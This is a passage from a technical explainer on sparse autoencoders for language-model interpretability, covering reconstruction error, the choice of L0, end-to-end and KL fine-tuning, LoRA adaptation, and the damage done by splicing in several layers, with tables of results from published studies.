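Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs that latents mix features. A latent's direction should barely overlap with activations that lack its feature, and the overlap grows when the latent absorbs parts of other features. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also performed best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that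 involve detecting a property of a text from a few latents. Many public SAEs, including those for much larger models, have an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two measures makes it fairly likely that an L0 of 20 or 50 is too low for these models. The evidence that 200 is correct is weaker. In one Gemma layer, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure was better for ruling out low values than for identifying the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. But if an L0 of around 200 is roughly right, raising it from 50 would improve both the reconstruction and the latents, though the explanation for each token would be longer.

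### Splitting the error into parts

Engels and colleagues studied the error vector $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ directly. They call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". Their main method is to predict the error from the original activation with a linear function. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the matrix that predicts it best, the activation splits into three pieces:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}\right)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

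Missing features should show up mostly in the linear error. If the SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error along that direction is the activation's whole component along it, which is a linear function of the activation. Errors that depend on which latents the SAE activates are harder to predict with a linear function, because the choice of active latents is not linear.

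"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation the SAE was given. It used about 247,000 activations from the Pile, 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing, and left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and it predicted less for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0.

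Shrinkage is at most part of what $\mathbf{B}$ corrects for. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If $\mathbf{B}$ corrected only for this, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they examined SAEs of increasing width with an L0 of about 60. The total error fell with width, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. They then fitted a power law with a constant term to the total error and extended both trends to larger SAEs. The fitted curve levelled off above the nonlinear error, which gave them three components:

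| Component | How they identify it | Expected change with width |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The part of the linear error that falls as the SAE becomes wider | Shrinks towards zero |
| Remaining linear error | The gap between the fitted curve's limit and the nonlinear error | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | What no linear function of the activation predicts | Stays |

For the SAE with about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The linear error includes the features missing from the dictionary. If such an SAE missed 20% of the variance, a wider dictionary with the same L0 could therefore reduce the missed variance by at most about 10 percentage points, and by less if some of the linear error remained. A higher L0 does reduce the nonlinear error.

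The flat trend is well supported only for the two middle layers in the main experiments, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased, but there are too few public SAEs for those layers to measure the trend well.

Both kinds of error harm the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each one back to the reconstruction separately, spliced the result into the model, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each error restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. For the SAE whose error is half linear and half nonlinear, each kind therefore accounts for about half of the added loss.

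The nonlinear error is an obstacle to higher compute scores. The SAE that Delisle and Tan trained for Gemma-2-9B increased the loss by 0.080 nats and scored 16% on the compute-optimal scale. If half of that increase also comes from linear error, removing all the linear error would reduce the added loss to about 0.040 nats and raise the score to about 37%.

Wider SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a narrower SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider SAE's error on that token well.

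### What the persistent error might be

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE makes with features it has already learned, and the linear error mostly of features it has not learned. Two of their experiments support this. They trained a new SAE on each kind of error from the same original SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.

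The other experiment tests how well a linear function of the error vector can predict its squared length. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s$. Each present feature adds $s^2$ to the squared length, which equals $s$ times the vector's component along that feature. A linear function can therefore predict the squared length perfectly. Engels and colleagues ran this test on 329 SAEs and found that the prediction was almost perfect for activations. It was notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features of the ordinary kind.

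These differences are consistent, but the 5-point gaps are small for two kinds of error that supposedly have different causes. The nonlinear error was still partly learnable and partly interpretable.

They also tested their method on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions. They added noise to these activations to simulate unstructured content, and to the SAE's output to simulate its mistakes. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method gave misleading results even without noise. Its accuracy on a real model therefore depends on how closely the model's activations resemble SAE reconstructions.

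Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show how an SAE can make errors on features it has learned. They analyse a simplified SAE with no biases, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. In one example, three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction. Because the directions partly oppose one another, it returns strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction misses a quarter of the activation's squared length.

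Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the same three directions would have reproduced the activation exactly, so the error comes from the encoder, not the dictionary. Cui and colleagues prove that their simplified SAE recovers the true features when the features are so sparse that two are hardly ever active together, and show that it can fail otherwise. Real SAEs are more flexible because they have separate encoder weights and biases.

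Engels and colleagues tested whether poor encoding causes most of the nonlinear error. They kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a good set of latents for each activation. This lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The search was greedy, so it may have missed better combinations, but the result is still evidence that the encoder is not the only cause of the nonlinear error.

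Another possibility is that models represent some things in ways that do not match the SAE's assumption of one direction per feature. Engels and other colleagues had already found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. An SAE can still reconstruct a circle, because a circle lies in a plane. With four latents, one for each direction along the plane's two axes, it can reproduce any point on the circle using two active latents. Such features require more active latents than features with a single direction, and they may be harder to interpret.

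Features that do not fit into any low-dimensional subspace would be a more serious problem. Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" representations of this kind in recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks. Large language models may have enough of them to explain much of the SAE error, and some of the error may be noise, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but both ideas are still conjecture.

### Comparison with random errors

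The size of a reconstruction error does not fully determine how much it changes the model's output. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with about two million tokens of text. He compared the effect of replacing each activation with its reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The two replacements changed the model's output by different amounts.

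The SAE reconstructions changed the model's output much more than the random points did. The KL divergence from the original output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, and the increase in cross-entropy loss was about two to four times as high. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, and neither did the accumulation of errors over many tokens, because the KL divergence was still more than twice as high when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as high as with the random points.

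The damage varied widely from token to token. Many SAE reconstructions did about as little damage as the random points, but others did far more. Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens had the largest gaps, except that tokens with a large gap at one layer often had one at other layers.

Gurnee called the errors pathological and thought that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model represents. But the random errors used for comparison affect the model unusually little. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them. If the model's later layers depended mainly on 100 of those dimensions, only about 13% of a random error's squared length would fall in them. An SAE's error would have a much larger share there because it contains pieces of real features.

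Later experiments support this explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, used a different kind of random error, which pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other errors in directions along which real activations differ, and more harmful than errors in arbitrary directions. This removes the reason to suspect that SAEs have a defect peculiar to them, but the added loss is still the same size.

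An experiment on grammar supports the view that the errors contain information the model uses. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post about Gemma-2 2B, examines how the model makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause comes between them. Removing the SAE errors in the residual stream destroyed the model's performance on this task, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in the later middle layers fully repaired it.

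The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information that later appears in ordinary latents. The post hypothesizes that models spread some features over several layers, which would make them hard to detect in any one layer. The experiment covered only one grammatical task, and because it removed the whole error, it can't show whether the linear or nonlinear part was responsible.

### Squared error and behaviour

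Training an SAE on squared error encourages it to reproduce the directions along which activations vary most, because leaving those out costs the most. How strongly a direction affects the model's predictions plays no part. A second term makes the earlier approximation of the change in loss for a small error $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ more accurate:

$$\Delta L \approx \mathbf{g}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\mathbf{H}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

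Here $\mathbf{g}$ is again the gradient of the loss, and $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term can be positive or negative, so it may largely cancel over many tokens. The second term depends on how sharply the loss curves along each direction of the error.

Suppose an SAE can reproduce only one of two directions. Activations have a variance of 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B. Each unit of squared error adds 0.001 nats to the language model's loss along A and 0.2 nats along B. An SAE that keeps A explains 99% of the variance but adds 0.2 nats by dropping B. One that keeps B explains only 1% of the variance but adds 0.1 nats. Training on squared error would favor keeping A, even though this increases the model's loss more.

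Real models show milder versions of this mismatch. When Gao and colleagues spliced SAEs into different layers of GPT-2 small, the added loss had no clear relationship with the reconstruction error. At the last layers, the error dropped but the added loss did not. The first token of each text had a lower relative error than other tokens, yet splicing in its reconstruction did more damage in the layers where its activation is unusually large. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model uses these large activations to control attention at later tokens, so even a small relative error there could matter.

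Squared error is still useful for comparing SAEs with the same L0 at a single site. The mismatch matters most in comparisons between layers, token positions, training methods and models. Some researchers avoid it by training SAEs partly on the model's outputs.

The experiments in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* suggest that the mismatch may grow with model size. Besides the two Pythia models discussed earlier, the log includes a separate comparison of three, all at a middle layer. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions and trained on ten million tokens. The last column shows how much splicing raised each model's loss, as a percentage of its original loss:

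| Active latents | Pythia model | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70M | 81.0% | 63% |
| 8 | 160M | 90.7% | 67% |
| 8 | 410M | 96.1% | 73% |
| 32 | 70M | 89.1% | 27% |
| 32 | 160M | 93.8% | 30% |
| 32 | 410M | 97.4% | 28% |
| 64 | 70M | 92.2% | 16% |
| 64 | 160M | 95.1% | 19% |
| 64 | 410M | 97.9% | 19% |

With eight active latents, the larger models had more of their variance explained but also a larger increase in loss. With 32 or 64, variance explained still rose with model size, but the increase in loss was nearly the same across models. In a larger set of experiments on only the 70M and 410M models, variance explained and the increase in loss were both greater for the 410M model at all six sparsity levels, from 8 to 256 active latents. To keep the increase in loss to 10%, the 70M model needed about 117 active latents and the 410M model about 188.

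The rise in variance explained is the more reliable part of this result, and it occurs because the larger models' activations have more total variance. Measures that do not divide by that total gave different results. With eight active latents, the average error relative to the length of the activation rose from 51% for the 70M model to 57% for the 410M model.

The evidence that reconstructions damage larger models more is weak. Like the earlier comparison, the three-model comparison has overlapping uncertainty ranges and undertrained SAEs. At the lowest L0, only 12 to 15% of the SAEs' latents were ever active in the evaluation. The log also covers only one training run per setting.

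Longer training greatly reduced the increase in loss. With 32 active latents, it lowered the increase to 10% for the 70M model and 8% for the 410M model. With eight active latents, where the two models had originally differed most, training on 50 million tokens cut the increase for the 70M model from 66% to 33%. The log has no matching run for the 410M model, so the difference between the models at low L0 may or may not persist with longer training.

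In Delisle and Tan's results for the Pythia models, the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions does not show a steady trend either. Gao and colleagues' comparison within the GPT-4 family is better evidence that larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct, but they measured squared error, not the effect on the models' predictions.

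## How far can the score be raised?

Training an SAE on the model's predictions, or adapting the model to the SAE, usually removes between a fifth and a half of the loss that splicing adds. This can raise the compute-equivalent score above 50% on small models, but rarely could on larger ones, because their scores start so low. The best-documented improvement on a model with more than seven billion parameters raises one SAE's score from 8% to 22%, by fixing a problem that is unusually severe in that model. Each method also has a drawback, and some change what the SAE explains.

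### Training on the model's predictions

Training on squared error ignores how much each error changes the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the output instead. Their end-to-end method splices the reconstruction into the language model during training, keeps the model's own weights frozen, and adjusts the SAE to minimise

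$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's output, $\hat{y}$ is the spliced model's output, and the second term is the usual L1 penalty. This formula does not require the reconstruction to resemble the activation, so a second version adds a penalty for squared differences between the spliced and original models' activations at all later layers.

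Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens of web text. The table compares SAEs with roughly similar L0. The number of tokens GPT-2 was trained on is unpublished. The scores in the last column therefore count only the 0.74 nats of reducible loss due to its 124 million parameters, which makes them lower bounds (author's arithmetic, with the refit constants).

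| Layer | Training method | L0 | Splice cost (nats) | Score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error | 18.4 | 0.101 | 49% |
| 2 | End-to-end | 18.6 | 0.043 | 73% |
| 2 | End-to-end, later layers matched | 17.9 | 0.039 | 75% |
| 6 | Squared error | 42.8 | 0.228 | 22% |
| 6 | End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 | 49% |
| 6 | End-to-end, later layers matched | 36.8 | 0.124 | 42% |
| 10 | Squared error | 74.9 | 0.202 | 26% |
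| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 0.131 | 40% |
| 10 | End-to-end, later layers matched | 70.2 | 0.144 | 37% |

Any realistic amount of training text would add enough reducible loss to push both 49% scores above 50%. End-to-end training therefore passes 50% in the middle of GPT-2 small, and at layer 2 even the ordinary SAE does. This hardly counts against Bushnaq, who made an exception for models this weak.

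End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Giving the ordinary SAEs two thirds more latents, or twice as much training text, made no noticeable difference to their results.

A more serious problem is that the spliced model can reach the same predictions in a different way. In a comparison of layer-6 SAEs that increased the model's loss by similar amounts when spliced in, the purely end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations, excluding the first token, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. This shrinkage does little harm to the predictions because later layers rescale the residual stream before reading from it. But those layers add their outputs to the stream itself, which is now much too short, and this changes the balance between old and new information.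 Activations in later layers were also much further from the originals with the end-to-end SAE than with the ordinary one.

The purely end-to-end SAEs also learned quite different latents when trained from a different random seed. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output, so a good score is not enough to identify the one that matches the model's own computation.

Matching the later layers largely fixes both problems. The activations there stay about as close to the originals as they do with an ordinary SAE, and different seeds produce similar latents. In an automated test, these latents were also as interpretable as ordinary ones at similar L0. The score is slightly lower at layers 6 and 10, but that seems acceptable for anyone who wants to know how the model reaches its predictions.

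One objection to training SAEs directly on the score is that doing so makes it a worse measure. Braun and colleagues reply that explanations should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. Their results support this reply for SAEs that are also trained to match the model's activations in later layers, but the results for purely end-to-end SAEs partly support the objection.

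### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training takes much more computation than ordinary training, mainly because it has to run the language model so much. Ordinary training needs one forward pass to collect activations, can stop that pass at the layer of interest, and can reuse the activations for several SAEs. Karvonen estimates that running the language model takes up to 48 times as much computation when six SAEs at a middle layer are trained end to end. The passes require four times as much computation, running every layer doubles that, and training the six SAEs without shared activations multiplies it by six.

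His alternative is to train on squared error as usual and bring in KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The fine-tuning loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The method recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch so that both terms have the same size. Without this, squared error could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, and researchers would have to find a suitable weight for each case.

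The fine-tune reduced the loss added by splicing in the autoencoder by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and 40, 80 or 160 active at once, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same 500 million tokens in about half the time. With only 20 active latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. Dropping squared error from the formula and fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost exactly the same loss but much worse reconstructions.

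A smaller loss did not reliably make the SAEs more useful. Karvonen also ran SAEBench, a set of tests based on practical uses of SAEs. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at identifying a concept from a single latent but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Its effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs trained end to end throughout did notably worse than the others on several tests, even though splicing them into the model raised its loss by a similar amount.

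McDougall and colleagues at Google applied the fine-tune to a few of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, adding a setting for the relative weight of the KL term. They trained the rest on reconstruction error, without the KL term.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, do the reverse. They freeze a finished SAE and train the language model around it. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

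$$\hat{h}(\mathbf{x}) = W_0\mathbf{x} + AB\mathbf{x}$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W_0$ is a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix and the adapter has rank 64, training adjusts about 295,000 numbers instead of 5.3 million. Training again minimizes the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using 15 million tokens of training text. They adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier ones could have changed how many latents were active. Across all widths, sparsity levels, layers and model sizes, adaptation removed 30 to 55% of the loss added by splicing and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats of it. The percentage removed was highest for larger models and for narrow SAEs with a low L0, possibly because there was more loss to remove.

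On Gemma-2-2B, an added loss of 0.17 nats after adaptation would score 9%, and one of 0.01 nats would score 84% (author's arithmetic). The second score is well above 50%, but adaptation may have contributed little to it. Adaptation never removed more than 55% of the added loss, so the SAE that ended at 0.01 nats added at most 0.022 nats before adaptation, which would already score at least 69% on Gemma-2-2B.

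Adaptation is also fast. For a TopK SAE with 18,432 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 nats after about 12 hours of training, including the SAE's own. End-to-end training took 243 hours to get there, and the ordinary SAE never got below 2.59. On Llama-3.2-1B, adaptation was faster at first, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss (2.67 against 2.70 nats). Chen and colleagues note that their end-to-end SAEs may not have converged even after more than a week. (The method also works with several SAEs at once, where the losses are far larger.)

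The drawback is that the score now describes a changed model. With adapters only after the SAE, the latents and their strengths stay the same, so any improvement comes from later layers making better use of the same reconstruction. Suppose an SAE has no latent for "this text is in French" but has latents for many French words. An adapter can let the next layer detect French from those words. The loss then falls, even though the SAE still has no latent for a feature that the original model used.

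Most of the improvement seems to come from a simple correction close to the SAE. In one experiment, adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all later layers. The correction lowers loss on average, but 37% of tokens had a higher loss after adaptation than before.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a changed model is unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that anyone already working with a spliced model gets one that behaves more like the original. They found that the adapted model's later activations were also slightly closer to the original ones, so adaptation did not improve its predictions by making its internal computation less like the original's. This is a good argument for running the adapted model with its SAE as a system in its own right, but a much weaker one for using the higher score as evidence about how well the SAE explains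 the original.

The adapters also have some effect without the SAE. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the adapted Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8% without its SAE and the original scored 70.0%, each with a standard error of 0.4 points. The adapted 2B and 27B models did slightly better than their originals. These differences are small, but a researcher studying the original model can't assume they are irrelevant.

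### Why the gains do not add up

Karvonen found that combining methods for reducing the added loss brings little extra benefit. Even if fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the model each halve the added loss, doing both doesn't reduce it to a quarter. He fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and then trained a small linear or nonlinear correction on its output. Either correction alone had achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but added almost nothing after it. Combinations with LoRA adapters on the language model also brought little extra improvement.

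He infers that these methods all remove the same easily corrected error, which squared-error training leaves behind. When he trained only a rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights instead of fine-tuning them all, he still got more than half of the improvement. This supports his inference because such an adapter is about the smallest change possible. But the comparisons used a single TopK SAE at one layer of one model, so the pattern may not hold for other SAEs, layers or models.

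If he is right, roughly half or more of the added loss would remain whichever of these methods was used. The table shows what three SAEs discussed earlier would score if the published reductions carried over to them. The KL fine-tune cut the added loss by 20 to 50%, and adaptation cut it by at most 55%. The author calculated all of the scores, using the refit constants and compute-optimal comparisons.

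| Residual-stream SAE | Splice cost (nats) | Score now | After a 20% cut | After a 50% cut | After a 55% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, middle layer, Wikipedia text | 0.089 | 26% | 33% | 49% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15, mixed text | 0.162 | 4% | 6% | 15% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23, mixed text | 0.30 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5% | 6% |

Halving the added loss can multiply a low score several times, but it still leaves the Llama SAEs far below 0.5. Two successive halvings would have raised the score at layer 15 to 0.36, but the gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller.

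### Taking out the dominant direction

Reconstructing the dominant direction in a model's activations uses up some of an SAE's latents. Delisle and Tan remove this direction before the SAE sees the activation and add it back afterwards. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, as a vector of length one, and $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation minus its mean, then

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{SAE}\left(\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}\right) + (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$$

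The model receives the exact value along the dominant direction, so all 64 active latents can represent the rest. The loss increases below come from one SAE of each kind per model, and the author again calculated the scores.

| Model | Splice cost, standard (nats) | Splice cost, direction removed (nats) | Reduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% | 8% to 22% |
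| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% | 4.2% to 5.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% | 30% to 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% | 13% to 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% | 16% to 16% |

The four other models in the experiment improved by between 0.6% and 8.3%. Qwen benefits much more because its standard SAE wastes many latents even on ordinary tokens. On tokens with extreme activations, which make up 1 to 3% of the text, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B pointed partly along the dominant direction. On ordinary tokens, only one to three did in the SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia, compared with 27 in Qwen's. Removing the direction freed over a third of the capacity of Qwen's SAE on nearly every token.

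This remedy adds one number per token that no latent explains. The number is also an extra coefficient, but that doesn't account for most of the improvement in reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan allowed only 63 latents alongside it, Qwen's SAE kept 99.4% of its improvement, and the SAEs for three other models kept 68 to 80%. The remedy is less demanding than slower training or a changed model, but it does little for most models.

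Even for Qwen, this does not raise the score to 50%. If a KL fine-tune could then remove another half of the added loss, the score would rise to about 44%, though the two methods may partly overlap. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found that their end-to-end SAE with matched later layers mostly stopped reproducing the dominant direction after the first token. Replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other texts, again excluding the first token, gave a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. Training on the output apparently led the SAE to drop a direction that training on squared error would have kept for no benefit.

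Measured against the compute Alibaba actually spent on Qwen, the improvement from removing the direction is from 1.3% to about 3.3%.

### More latents, or more active ones

The comparisons so far have kept the SAE's width and L0 roughly fixed, and there may be more to gain without changing either. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its parameter-free change to SAE training improved both explained variance and loss recovered at matched L0 on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. But we can infer little about compute from loss recovered without the underlying losses.

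The simplest way to raise the score is to relax the limits. The ordinary SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small show how much the score depends on L0. Their scores are lower bounds, calculated as before (author's arithmetic).

| Layer | L0 | Splice cost (nats) | Score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.101 | 49% |
| 2 | 73.5 | 0.016 | 89% |
| 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 22% |
| 6 | 69.4 | 0.144 | 37% |
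| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 26% |
| 10 | 162.7 | 0.122 | 42% |

At layer 2, using four times as many active latents helps more than end-to-end training does. Increasing the width again has less effect than increasing the number of active latents. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2 small, doubling the width from 3,072 latents reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 12%, while doubling the number of active latents from 64 reduced it by 24%.

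Braun and colleagues compared their SAEs only up to an L0 of 300 because an SAE with 768 active latents could reproduce GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations exactly.

The drawback of a wider SAE, one with more latents, is that it can split one feature into many narrow ones. In the layer-6 dictionaries for GPT-2 small, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step". The end-to-end SAE with matched later layers had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. It used only about 15,000 latents, compared with 26,000 for the ordinary one, and splicing it into the model raised the loss slightly less. Many of the ordinary SAE's finer distinctions therefore seem to have contributed little to the model's predictions.

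Raising the score moderately may not harm the latents themselves. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs for Gemma 3 1B with a higher L0 or more latents performed better without a significant effect on automated interpretability scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that many SAEs have an L0 too low to learn clean features. But automated tests score latents one at a time, so they don't measure how much longer the explanation of each token becomes as L0 rises.

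## What happens when several layers are replaced, or the model is given a task?

Splicing in several SAEs at once damages a language model far more than splicing in one. Four to seven ordinary SAEs raise the loss of Gemma-2-9B by 1.6 to 2.4 nats, which puts its compute-equivalent score below 0.01% under the public scaling law. The damage looks much smaller on multiple-choice tests, where a single SAE lowers the accuracy of Gemma 2 models by about one to six percentage points. But few researchers have run such tests, and those described below don't include tasks that need many correct steps in a row.

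### Why errors build up

In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its answer by finding which features in early layers activate which features in later ones. This requires a decomposition at every layer along the way, so a score for one layer is weak evidence of whether the whole path can be reconstructed.

Suppose a researcher splices SAEs into layers 10 and 20. The first SAE passes on its reconstruction, which differs from the true activation by an error $\boldsymbol{\delta}_{10}$. The next ten layers transform that error along with everything else. If $\mathbf{J}$ describes how they transform small changes, the second SAE outputs approximately

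$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{20} \approx \mathbf{x}_{20} + \mathbf{J}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_{10} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_{20}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}_{20}$ is the error that the second SAE makes on its distorted input. It is likely to be larger than the error on a clean activation, because the SAE never saw such inputs in training. (The second SAE can also remove part of the inherited error, if its latents don't represent it.)

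In an early experiment from 2024, researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small, ran the rest of the model, and reconstructed the activations at each later layer. Most replacements at early layers increased both the squared error and the number of active latents in the later SAEs. The SAE at layer 9 did badly whichever earlier layer they replaced.

### The loss with several SAEs

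Chen and colleagues inserted sets of Llama Scope SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 131,000 latents and 50 active at once. They then adapted the model to each set with 15 million tokens of training, using the low-rank method described earlier. They give these losses in figures:

| Number of SAEs | Layers | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
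| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 | plotted only |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |

A loss of almost 10 nats is worse than that of a unigram model, which ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. Five SAEs did more damage than seven, but the sets contain different layers, and some combinations are evidently worse than others.

Seven SAEs together also seem to raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the Llama Scope evaluation, splicing in a single residual-stream SAE raised the loss by at most about 0.54 nats, at layer 23. Seven increases of that size would total 3.8 nats. If the unmodified model's loss on this text is between 2 and 2.5 nats, the seven SAEs added more than 5 (author's arithmetic). The comparison is rough because the texts differ and an SAE at layer 28 could raise the loss more than one at layer 23.

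Adaptation removes most of this damage. With three SAEs, the adapted model has a lower loss than the original model with a single SAE. Because the SAEs stay frozen, much of the information must still get through them, and a large part of the damage probably comes from layers receiving inputs they cannot use properly. However, Chen and colleagues adapted layers before and between the SAEs as well as after them, so the latents describe the activations of a changed model. The paper does not establish whether circuits found this way are more faithful to the original.

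Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tested directly whether the costs of single layers add up. If $\Delta_S$ is the loss added by splicing SAEs into a set of layers $S$, they define "overinteraction" as

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

A positive value means that the SAEs do more damage together than the sum of the damage each does alone. For ordinary SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, the value was strongly negative, especially when few latents were active. One plausible reason is that the SAEs drop some of the same information, so the sum counts that loss more than once. The Llama estimate is positive, so the sum is a poor guide to the joint damage and can be too high or too low.

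Replacing several layers at once raises the loss a lot, even when the increase is less than the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, 160 of them active, on Gemma-2-9B, and spliced them into four, five or seven layers between layers 2 and 26. The loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, depending on which layers were replaced. On the compute-optimal scale, the smallest increase scores about 0.0005% (author's arithmetic). The scaling law is a rough guide for performance so far below the original model's, but even if the reducible loss were four times the law's estimate, the score would be only about 0.2%. Gao and colleagues reported 10% for GPT-4, but they replaced only one layer.

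The same paper proposes residualized SAEs as a remedy. Much of the activation at one layer is a linear function of the activation a few layers earlier, and ordinary SAEs relearn this shared content at every layer. A residualized SAE learns only the remainder. The reconstruction at a later layer is the SAE's output plus a linear prediction from the *reconstructed* earlier layer. On Gemma-2-9B, this roughly halved the added loss, to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats.

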